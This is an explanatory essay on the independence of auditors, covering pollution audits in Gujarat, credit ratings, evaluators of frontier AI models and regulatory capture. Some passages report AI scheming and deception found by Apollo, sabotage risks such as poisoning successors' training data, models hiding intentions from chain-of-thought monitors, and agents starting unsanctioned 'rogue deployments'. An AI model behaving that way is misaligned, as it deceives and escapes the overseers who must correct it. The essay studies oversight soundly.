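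The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose either. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was ready to act on them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was no more than 50% over.

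### Which part did the work?

The researchers tested the four changes as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at plants still under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

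There are good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat readings. If no one checks an assigned auditor's work, the plant can bribe the auditor for a favorable report. And if the fixed fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement, the auditor again has a reason to invent the numbers. In the earlier inequality, assignment lowers G, repeat readings raise q, and a well-paid job that the auditor could lose raises L.

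This matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the bundle of reforms. From 2015, software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a set fee. The regulator had also approved repeat readings by outside experts, but in 2019 its own officials were still reviewing the reports instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

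The version Gujarat adopted therefore lowers G but may not improve q much. It could still be a large improvement on the old system. But the 80% figure is for the whole package, so it can't be attributed to random assignment alone.

Other states studied the scheme and did not adopt it. In August 2025, India's government issued national rules on environmental auditors. The rules include random selection and bar auditors from projects where they have personal or financial links (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that the rules leave too much to officials' discretion and do not correct the auditors' incentives. It favors having officials verify a sample of audits, which is close to the part of the scheme that Gujarat left out.

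### Ratings that the borrower buys

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors bought the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers instead, partly because investors could easily copy a rating that someone else had paid for. A bank that wanted a good rating for a new security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the highest rating.

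Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of those it rated that highly in 2006. The fact that borrowers paid for the ratings can't explain the whole failure, because nearly everyone else was also too optimistic about house prices, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest it contributed. In one, an agency's own monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. In the other, the ratings of an agency paid by borrowers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

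The United States came close to trying something like the Gujarat system. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to give each complex security its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced this with a study by the SEC, and no assignment system followed. Even after a crisis that cost the world trillions of dollars, borrowers still choose and pay the agencies.

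### Which ties can rules cut?

Lawmakers can ban consulting, make people wait before they change jobs, and take the choice of auditor away from the client. The Gujarat case shows that they can also keep the auditor's pay from depending on the client's wishes, and that this can change what auditors report. Political resistance, more than any lack of a workable design, has kept this reform out of financial auditing.

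Some psychologists doubt that incentives are the whole problem. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that auditors who identify with a client favor it without noticing. The audit firms in Gujarat changed their reports as soon as the incentives changed, which suggests they had known what they were doing. But another engineer can repeat a pollution reading. An auditor estimating the value of a ten-year contract has much more room for unconscious bias, and a second auditor's different estimate would not prove the first wrong.

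A small pool of experts is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year of the experiment, but only four firms now audit nearly all of the largest US companies. If a company buys consulting from two of them and wants to replace the third as its auditor, it has one candidate left, and every new rule against conflicts shrinks the choice further. A regulator may also hesitate to close one of four firms, which makes L smaller than it looks. In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it complied with their agreement. Many observers thought prosecutors did not want to reduce the four firms to three.

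There are also few people who can examine the most capable AI models, and many of them trained at the companies that build those models. A waiting period can keep them from auditing a former employer for a few years, but it can't undo what they learned there.

Independence rules can't remove errors that come from shared training, because they only change what auditors have to gain or lose. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors whose readings they repeated, which made them very good at catching auditors who lied about a reading. But if the standard procedure had missed a pollutant, the engineers would have missed it too, and honest auditors would have earned a bonus for agreeing with them.

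## Who will pick and pay the auditors of AI companies?

An outside evaluator usually gets to test an unreleased AI model because the developer chose to allow it. A listed company must have its accounts audited, so if it drops one accounting firm it must hire another. An AI developer that drops its evaluator usually doesn't have to replace it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to the next model.

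### Working by invitation

METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It has never taken money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, quotes METR as saying that it had received computing credits from companies and had no formal commitments from them about access.

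At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at 15 to 20 people and METR's at 21 to 50. They say evaluators in general are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

In 2025, Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in the system card, said it had since largely fixed the cause, and released a later version. Apollo's willingness to object is some evidence of its independence, but Anthropic still decided how to respond.

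Most evaluators get the same kind of API access as ordinary customers. They rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model, and often have only days. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model during a test, which can make the earlier results useless.

### What METR saw in 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a cooperative developer let an outsider see. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

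Between August and October, a small team at METR read the whole report, including passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. The team also saw a draft critique by an internal Anthropic group, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR had tested the models before, but most of what it used in the review came from Anthropic.

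METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, to learn what the documents might have left out. Several were about the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Monitors read this text to catch bad intentions, but a model punished in training for what it writes there may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

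This correction is the best evidence in the review that questions from outsiders help. Anthropic seems to have found the problem only because METR made it check, so it may not have been hiding anything.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact other staff too, but METR had completed only one interview before it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen person would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and twenty interviews would have an 88% chance. METR said its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

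Anthropic's redactions were small and covered how the company filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR considered them reasonable and judged that only the details about differences between models mattered to its conclusions. METR could tell readers this without revealing the details, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

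Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, but it made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the argument. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that would reveal the goal to a monitor.

The number of significant issues fell from 6 in an earlier draft of the review to 3 in the final version, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to 9. Much of the drop came from improvements to Anthropic's report, which is a good result, but readers of the final review could not trace each change. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it published its reviews of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on how they differed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR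 for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### What METR left out

In early 2026, METR tried a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make one hard to shut down.

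The companies had no right to approve this report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so readers cannot assume that the published results are typical of the companies METR approached.

METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected smaller decisions. It did not push back on many redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions.

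A careful author would cut some of those claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR accepts no money from AI companies, and by its own account the relationship still influenced what it published. Paying auditors from another source would therefore leave an important tie to the companies in place.

### Four levels of assurance

"Outside audit" can mean three weeks of queries or years of access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind they are looking at:

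| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
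| AAL-3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware as well, with unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

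They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of one product can be correct and still mislead if the company uses a more dangerous model internally, or later gives the audited model new tools. They therefore suggest that certificates lapse when the conditions behind them change.

Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members may own some if they disclose it, because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies and cannot quickly sell shares in a private firm. Someone who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor from elsewhere. But a lead auditor could sign off on work done by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring a personal signature partly for that reason.

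An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. But there are so few frontier developers that Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit than the 10% or 15% of income used in accounting.

Some of these ideas already appear in AEF-1, the first standard for evaluations of frontier AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and other evaluators founded in December 2025. Under the standard, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and must be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as a failure.

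An evaluator can cite AEF-1 when a developer offers worse terms. But evaluators wrote it for themselves, and a developer can refuse to work with anyone who insists on it. An evaluator on fixed pay can also still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recognise this, and warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Yet their scheme still lets the audited company pay at the two levels that are feasible now. It requires another source of money only at AAL-3 and above. They call for urgent research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026, but do not recommend one.

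Some of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, which could carry out such audits, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Their employers would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposals, which is a reason to check the cost estimates and the claims about demand. The warning about companies choosing their own auditors is hardly self-serving, though, because the companies now choose these organisations.

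### What governments have asked for

The White House accord of September 2026 committed its signatories to use outside auditors but set no dates. Six companies have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, and they aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

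The accord also does not define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely forbids in accounting. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the gap is real.

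Several other schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also carries, reports where the main bills stand. In the table, they appear beside the accord and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

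| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who licenses the auditor | What the audit is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Nobody | Monitoring model safety | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Typically the developer | The bill requires a licence | Reports to federal overseers | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer | The state's consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Helping certified companies in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
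| California's SB 813 | Typically the developer | The state attorney general | A shield from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Nobody | Evidence for the EU's AI Office | Voluntary to sign |

In the three IVO schemes, the developer would typically pay as well. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If major models keep coming out about every 110 days, three or four more will appear before then.

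The EU code already expects developers who sign it to use independent evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones. That exception could matter a lot while there are so few. A company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, so it has some incentive to accept outside evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

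An auditor who finds a serious danger under the accord or the EU code can report it but cannot stop the release. In Europe, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Under the accord, the company decides, so an auditor's best hope is to persuade the board. A developer who fails to get one of Connecticut's certificates loses an advantage in court but can still sell the model.

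### The case for licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. Private regulators compete to work out how developers should achieve those outcomes, and the government licenses the regulators and holds them to account. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, is another leading advocate. Fathom has turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation and backed California's bill.

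Supporters of private verifiers argue mainly that they would know more and act faster than legislators. Legislators understand the models less well than the developers do, and a rule written today may be useless in a year. A private verifier can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests as soon as a new danger appears. Competition should reward the verifiers that find the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing under public supervision keeps any single institution from having too much power over AI.

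The main reply, published in AI Frontiers, is that competition may reward leniency instead of good tests if developers choose and pay the verifiers. A developer choosing among Connecticut's five possible IVOs would have an incentive to look for the one that is easiest to satisfy.

Supporters of IVOs can answer that an overly lenient verifier will lose its licence. In the earlier inequality for auditors, a licence raises L, what a verifier loses if caught. But the threat deters leniency only if q, the chance of being caught, is high enough, so the government has to be able to recognise a lenient verifier. If officials know too little to write the rules, they may also know too little to do that.

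Judging verifiers by results would avoid some of that difficulty, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose one verifier certifies six developers who each have a 0.5% chance of a serious accident per year, and a lenient rival certifies six with a 2% chance. Over five years, the strict verifier has an 86% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 55% chance. The government would often have no accident to act on, even though the lenient verifier was certifying developers with four times the annual risk.

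IVOs therefore look more promising for common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, where a lenient verifier would soon have a visibly worse record. For rare catastrophes, the government would need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

The advocates also have ties to AI companies. Hadfield once advised OpenAI on policy, and she wrote an early paper on regulatory markets with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Developers would also gain directly from the liability protection in some of these bills. These interests do not refute the argument about speed, but legislators could adopt licensed verifiers without giving developers any protection in return.

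### Would an insurer be stricter?

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance for harm to others. An insurer that misjudged the danger would lose its own capital.

Let p be the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm it would do, and C the most the policy pays. If the developer is liable for the whole harm, the insurer's average yearly loss is

p × (the smaller of H and C)

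Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion and the insurer thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident at least that expensive. It would have to charge $10 million a year to break even. If the true chance is 0.5%, it will lose $40 million a year on average, so it has a strong reason to send in good auditors and listen to them. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees has the opposite incentive.

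An insurer whose policy is capped at $10 billion has too little financial reason to prevent larger losses. If an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, a 0.1% annual chance of it costs society an average of $1 billion a year but costs the insurer only $10 million. A safeguard that reduced the harm to $100 billion would save the insurer nothing, because it would still have to pay the full $10 billion. And no insurer would pay a claim after human extinction.

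The US government requires such insurance for nuclear power but still faces this limit. Operators must carry $500 million of cover for each site, and an industry pool pays for damage above that, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The law limits the industry's liability beyond this amount.

Insurers can also badly misjudge risks when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold what amounted to insurance on mortgage securities, and the US government had to commit about $180 billion to rescue it. The staff who sold the contracts earned bonuses years before the losses occurred. Insurers have even less history from which to calculate premiums for AI risks, and some have asked governments for permission to exclude those risks from their policies. If the law required cover that nobody wanted to sell, the government would have to provide it or let developers operate without it.

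Insurance seems better suited to moderately large accidents that happen often enough to price. Brundage and colleagues also consider auditors paid by insurers a promising option for those accidents.

### A common fund and assigned auditors

Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy into a common fund that an independent body could use to hire auditors. Cost is no obstacle. If a high-assurance audit cost $5 million a year, Anthropic could have paid for it with about forty minutes of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

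Auditors would then have to please whoever runs the fund. If the industry ran it, developers would still choose their auditors, but collectively. If a government ran it, officials could cut the budget after an awkward finding or favour auditors who shared their politics. A levy fixed by law for several years would make such budget cuts harder.

A public body could also assign auditors at random, as the experimenters did in Gujarat. But AI evaluators are less interchangeable than people who measure pollution. SecureBio assesses biological risks and Apollo looks for deception, so swapping them at random would produce worse audits. It would be better to assign only the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire specialists.

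The pool of possible lead auditors is still small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Many of them know people at the companies, and assigning auditors at random doesn't remove those ties.

Neither reform would work well without a legal right of access. METR already has independent funding, and it still had to let companies withdraw quietly. Even if a developer could not choose its auditor, it could still punish a harsh report by delaying documents, limiting queries or withdrawing the free tokens the auditor uses for other research. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. A fund and random assignment would make it much easier for auditors to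 do this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would put evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Developers would also have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. The power to block training goes well beyond anything in the White House accord.

An evaluator based at the company can see a training run while there is still time to stop it, whereas reviewers who receive a finished report can only ask what happened. A law could also give evaluators the right to show a public authority the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted after METR's stay in the autumn of 2026.

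Evaluators who stay at one company for a long time may come to see its problems as the staff see them. Bank regulators have kept examiners inside the largest US banks for many years. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but developers would worry about evaluators taking their secrets to competitors, and each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

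Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the law would cover. Anthropic already has evaluators on its premises, so it would probably find the requirement easier to meet than a rival that has none. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But a power to block training could also be used against Anthropic. That power makes Amodei's proposal much more convincing, because an evaluator who found a danger could take it to someone other than the company's own managers.

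## Can a government that depends on AI still regulate it?

Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator who found a danger could report it to a government with the power to block the training run. But officials would have to be willing to use it. The US government buys AI systems, has used them in war and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Some of its senior officials came from the industry, and AI companies spend heavily to influence others.

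*Regulatory capture* is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. It does not require bribery, and captured regulators may believe they are doing their job well.

### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

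In Stigler's account, industries tend to get their way because a few companies share the gains from a favourable rule, while millions of people share the costs. Let b be what someone stands to gain or lose from a rule, d the amount by which they can change its chance of passing, and c the cost of trying. It pays them to try if

d·b > c

Suppose a rule would give five companies $200 million each and cost 100 million households $20 each. Households would lose twice as much in total as the companies gained. But a company that could raise the rule's chances of passing by 10 percentage points would pay up to $20 million to do so. A household with the same influence, which none has, would pay at most $2.

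Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them and where the railways had less to fear from competition with them. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public interest seems to have mattered too. Concentrated interests have an advantage, but they can lose. In 1978 Congress opened the airline business to newcomers, although most of the large carriers had opposed it.

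An industry can also capture a regulator through information that only the industry holds. Suppose a safety system fails 4% of the time, but the developer's own tests, run under favourable conditions, show a failure rate of 1%. An agency that can afford only a few accurate tests might give its own results a fifth of the weight and the developer's the rest. It would then estimate the rate at 1.6%, even though nobody had lied to it or pressured it. If it could afford enough tests to give its own results half the weight, its estimate would rise to 2.5%.

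Evidence is mixed on how moving between agencies and companies affects officials' strictness. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues' *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps to show off their skills. So the hope of being hired can make an official stricter or more lenient, depending on what the future employer wants.

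The legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler process, *cultural capture*, in which regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or meet socially. An official who shares an industry's outlook will find its arguments natural and its critics naive, even with no prospect of a job in that industry.

### Capture or honest agreement?

A regulator may also agree with an industry because the industry is right. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture far too readily. They say an accuser should state what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and could plausibly have caused it.

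Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. Under *weak* capture, the industry has made the rules worse, but they still do more good than harm, so abolishing the agency would hurt the public.

Their test is hard to apply to AI because experts disagree about what the public interest requires, but some kinds of evidence still help. A policy that changed when the companies' interests changed, without any new information about safety, would suggest capture. If experts with no stake in the industry had reached the same view as the regulator, that would suggest honest agreement.

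### What AI companies spend

OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from about $280,000 to slightly over $3 million. Meta spent around $26 million in 2025, though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

Campaign contributions are larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

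New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, is a good case for Carpenter and Moss's test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

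The fines changed in the direction the industry wanted after it had pushed hard, and that pressure may plausibly have caused the change. But Hochul also had a respectable reason for the new version, which brought the law closer to California's and spared developers two sets of rules. The final law also still gives developers duties they would not otherwise have, so this looks like weak capture at most.

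The industry did worse in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Several large companies and investors favoured the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Staff move in both directions between government and the AI industry. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, came from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report shaped California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic, which had endorsed that law, later made him its chief global affairs officer.

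These moves make government and AI companies more likely to share an outlook, and a cooling-off period would not change that. But none of them is evidence of a bad decision. California's law would probably look much the same if Cuéllar had never gone to Anthropic, and the British institute could hardly test frontier models without people who had worked on them.

### Do the leading labs want rules that burden their rivals?

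Critics also accuse some AI companies of wanting too much regulation. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's plan in November 2026. He had earlier accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

This version of capture is closer to Stigler's original theory, in which companies use the state to keep out competitors. A rule can do that even if it applies equally to everyone. A $5 million annual audit would be a negligible expense for Anthropic, but it would cost a start-up with sales of $50 million 10% of its revenue.

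One precedent is the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, supported it, and competitors complained that its limits on advertising would protect the lead of Philip Morris's Marlboro brand. Public health groups had also wanted the law for years. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", because both groups had reason to support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists' objections to alcohol could be right even though bootleggers profited from the ban.

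Sacks's critics can reply that legislators know how to protect small companies. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of revenue. The power to block risky training that Amodei proposes would also affect the leading labs first, because they train the most capable models. A company that wanted to hold back smaller rivals would probably lobby for a different rule, such as an expensive licence for every developer.

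That answers the charge about start-ups better than the charge about close competitors. A developer just behind the frontier might need to take more risks to catch up, and a safety rule could stop it. Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on how dangerous the risks are, which Sacks and Amodei already disagree about.

The industry's divisions make complete capture less likely. Stigler's theory works best when companies want the same thing, as the airlines mostly did. Anthropic and OpenAI's president are funding opposite sides, so officials at least hear two accounts of the facts from people who understand the technology.

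### When the state is a customer

Even without company lobbying, a government that uses AI would have its own reasons to avoid limiting AI, including money. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The government restricts chip exports for national security, so the arrangement gave it a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise have blocked. It had also taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that August.

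Rivalry with other states can also discourage regulation. Officials who think China will press ahead anyway may see a pause at an American company as a pure loss, even if the evidence of danger is strong. They can think this without being captured by the industry, and they may be right in a particular case. But an AI company can use the same argument against almost any rule.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted an AI product without the limits its maker had set. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three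 days to accept, but it refused.

Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the government's record of reasons "slim".

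Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. That was hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

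A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the charge of retaliation and accepted that restrictions on a model could make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The law they applied covers a supplier who manipulates a product in a way that could deny its use, even if the supplier has good intentions.

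Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

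The Pentagon has a serious argument. In a democracy, elected governments and legislatures decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object during an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to ban contractors from using Anthropic's products in unrelated work, as the overturned order did.

In the dispute, a company wanted to keep two limits on the use of its model, and its customer, the Pentagon, wanted them removed. Any law on autonomous weapons or surveillance would restrict the Pentagon, so it can't judge impartially whether the country needs one. Congress and the courts are less directly involved, but they too may defer to military need. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's losses against interference in how the military gets "vital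 AI technology" in wartime (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026).

The government depended more on AI in general than on Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it could not do without the model overnight, but it could turn to other developers. A government can be hard on one company as long as another will sell it something similar. A safety rule that applied to all of them would hurt the government much more.

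### Officials who write rules with AI

Governments also use AI in regulation itself. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. The Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025 to help its staff review documents. Some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies.

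Reviewers can catch an invented study by looking it up, but an omission is harder to notice. If a model drafts a rule on AI testing and leaves out a danger that its training data rarely mention, officials who check the draft line by line may never think of it. Developers may use similar models to write their comments on the draft and miss the same danger. Nobody has shown that a model slanted a rule towards the company that made it, and shared blind spots seem a more likely problem than favouritism.

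A regulator could reduce this risk by having people list the dangers a rule should cover before any model drafts it. That would take longer, and officials want to use AI for the job because it is fast.

### The American and British testers

The US government's main testing centre for AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release.

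In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, quoted two former government officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

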